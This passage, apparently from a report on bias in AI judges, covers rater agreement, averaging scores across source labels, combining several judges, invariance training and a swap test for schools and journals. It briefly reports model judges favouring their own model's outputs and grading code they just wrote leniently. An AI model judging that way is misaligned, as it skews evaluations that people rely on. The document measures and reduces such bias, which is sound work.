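A rubric, which gives each stated criterion its own score, helps most when the criteria leave little room for opinion. For example, labels hardly changed the models' yes-or-no answers about violence in the Italian stories. But separate criteria aren't enough, since Chae and colleagues' judges scored four qualities separately and the self-label raised all four scores.

A shared rubric doesn't guarantee that judges agree, either. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, gave three judges the same rubric with scores from 0 to 4. On one set of responses, all three gave the same score 81% of the time, yet their average kappa was only 0.26. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

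kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each gave the top score to a random 90% of responses, they would agree on at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them without reading any. Demir and colleagues used a weighted measure of agreement that counts large disagreements more heavily, and obtained averages from 0.26 to 0.39 across four sets of ratings.

### Averaging over the same set of labels

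Another remedy is to rate every text under the same labels and average the scores. Each average then has three parts:

average score = score from the text alone + average steady effect + average text-specific effect

The steady part is the same for every text, so only the text-specific part can distort the ranking.

In the invented scores below, text P deserves 6.5 and text Q deserves 6.3. The expert label adds 0.4 points, the AI label subtracts 0.4, and the student label has no consistent effect.

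| Text | Score from the text alone | "Expert" | "Student" | "AI" | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, steady effects only | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Q, steady effects only | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| P, with text-specific effects | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Q, with text-specific effects | 6.3 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

With steady effects only, Q would beat P by 6.7 to 6.1 if Q had the expert label and P the AI label. Averaging across the labels ranks P first again. In the last two rows, the labels also change P's scores by −0.5, +0.2 and −0.3, and Q's by the opposite amounts. These changes average −0.2 for P and +0.2 for Q, which is still enough to rank Q first, although it is the weaker text.

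Averaging scores over more labels would help if the labels' text-specific effects were unrelated. Six labels would then reduce a standard deviation of 0.22 points, the figure for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Popov's own texts, to 0.22 ÷ √6 ≈ 0.09. But anyone who can replace a label can usually remove it, which takes fewer model calls, so averaging is mainly useful when a system has to show some name or when a missing name counts against a text.

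An average also hides disagreement. Demir and colleagues point out that a response with scores of 10 and 2 averages 6, so it beats one with two scores of 5. The University of Zurich suggests running an evaluation both with and without the source. If the two scores are far apart, a person can review the text.

### Several judges and new conversations

Popov suggests averaging the scores of several models, which dilutes a bias that only one of them has. In Popov's second study, self-preference was +0.34 points for Sol, −0.28 for Sonnet and +0.55 for Argon. Averaging the three judges' scores would shrink these effects to +0.11, −0.09 and +0.18. The penalty for AI names would stay at 0.12 points because all three judges had it.

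The University of Zurich also recommends checking results with a second model, but all four models in the study it describes lowered their agreement when the author was Chinese. Models may share other mistakes too. When Gloire and Mitra combined the guesses of Qwen and Llama, the combined first guess was right 41.8% of the time, no better than Qwen's 42.3% alone.

The median protects better than the mean against one extreme score. If three judges give a statement 85, 80 and 0 points, the mean is 55 and the median is 80.

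Moving the rating to a new conversation removes the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when a model checked code it had just written. It's an easy change, but it doesn't remove source labels from the prompt or the judge's preference for the style of its own model family.

### Training for invariance

Developers could instead train the judge not to react to labels. Demir and colleagues trained a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, to give equally good answers regardless of the user's race or gender when neither matters. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in a word such as "black" or "white". In one pair, a black person and a white person ask how to reach a long-term savings goal. A reviewing model sorted the pairs by whether race or gender should affect the answer, and the main experiments used only the 1,737 pairs where neither should.

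In the standard method, the chat model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. This increased the bias because the reward model gave extra points to answers the chat model had written for the group named in the prompt, so training reinforced the chat model's different treatment of the two users.

The most successful alternative compares the two groups of answers under the same prompt. For the black user's prompt,

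gap = average reward of answers written for the black user − average reward of answers written for the white user, with the racial terms swapped

The method calculates a matching gap for the white user's prompt and applies a penalty of

penalty = ½ × (first gap)² + ½ × (second gap)²

Gaps of 0.6 and 0.2 would give a penalty of 0.20. Training then adjusts the reward for each answer to shrink the gaps. Because each pair has its own penalty, a bias on one question can't cancel an opposite bias on another.

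This method produced answers of similar general quality to those from standard training and scored higher for consistency of advice and tone. But the gap between groups on a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people still grew during training, only more slowly. When the training data also included questions where race or gender matters, the gap ended as large as with standard training. The consistency scores are also open to doubt, because they came from the three judges with low kappa, whose prompts included the user's race or gender.

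Developers could adapt Demir and colleagues' method by showing a judge the same essay under two source labels and penalising the gap between its average ratings. The researchers didn't test authorship labels or train a model to grade. Training would also have to reward accuracy, because a judge that gave every essay a 6 would have no gap. Developers would also need to decide which criteria a source may affect.

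### A swap test for a school, journal or benchmark

A remedy that works for one judge may not work for another, so an organisation should test its own judge on its own kind of text. Such testing is inexpensive. Popov's two studies cost about $36 and $48, or 0.2 to 0.3 cents per rating.

Suppose a school uses a judge to mark 600 essays from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 5. It could run the test as follows.

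1. Set a threshold. If 150 of the essays score between 4.5 and 5.5, about 15 lie within any tenth of a point near the pass mark. A label that lowered every score by 0.1 would therefore fail about 15 more students. If the school won't accept more than that, the average label effect must be smaller than 0.1 points.
2. Choose the labels. The school picks two student names and "ChatGPT", and puts them where they would appear in practice, such as in the names of uploaded files.
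3. Add meaningless edits. File names ending in "_v2" and "_copy" show how much scores change when the name says nothing about the author.
4. Collect the ratings. The judge rates 100 randomly chosen past essays twelve times under each of the five file names, in random order and in a new conversation each time. The 6,000 ratings would cost $11 to $20 at Popov's prices, but longer essays or written feedback would cost more.
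5. Analyse by essay. For each essay, the school subtracts the average score under one name from the average under another, then averages the 100 differences.

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.27 points, their average has a standard error of 0.27 ÷ √100 = 0.027 and a 95% interval of about ±0.05. The judge passes this part if the whole interval lies between −0.1 and +0.1, which requires a measured effect of at most about 0.05 in either direction.

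Opposite effects on different essays can cancel out and leave a small average, so the school should also compare each essay's pass rates. If an essay passes nine times out of twelve under one student's name and five times under the other's, the rates differ by 33 percentage points. Suppose the absolute differences average 8 points for the two student names and 3 points for "_v2" and "_copy". The student's name then changes roughly 5 more results in 100 than a meaningless edit does. The school's limit of 15 essays in 600 is 2.5 in 100, so this judge would fail even if its average label effect were zero.

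A journal could run the same test with institutions as labels and count how many recommendations change. Popov argues that how much bias to tolerate depends on the harm from both kinds of error, to applicants as well as to those who decide. A journal might therefore set a stricter limit for rejections without review than for suggestions to authors. For a benchmark, the limit should depend on how close the ranked models are. If two models are 0.05 points apart, a label effect of 0.1 could reverse their order.

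The test needs repeating whenever the provider updates the model or the organisation changes the software around it, because either can alter a label's effect.
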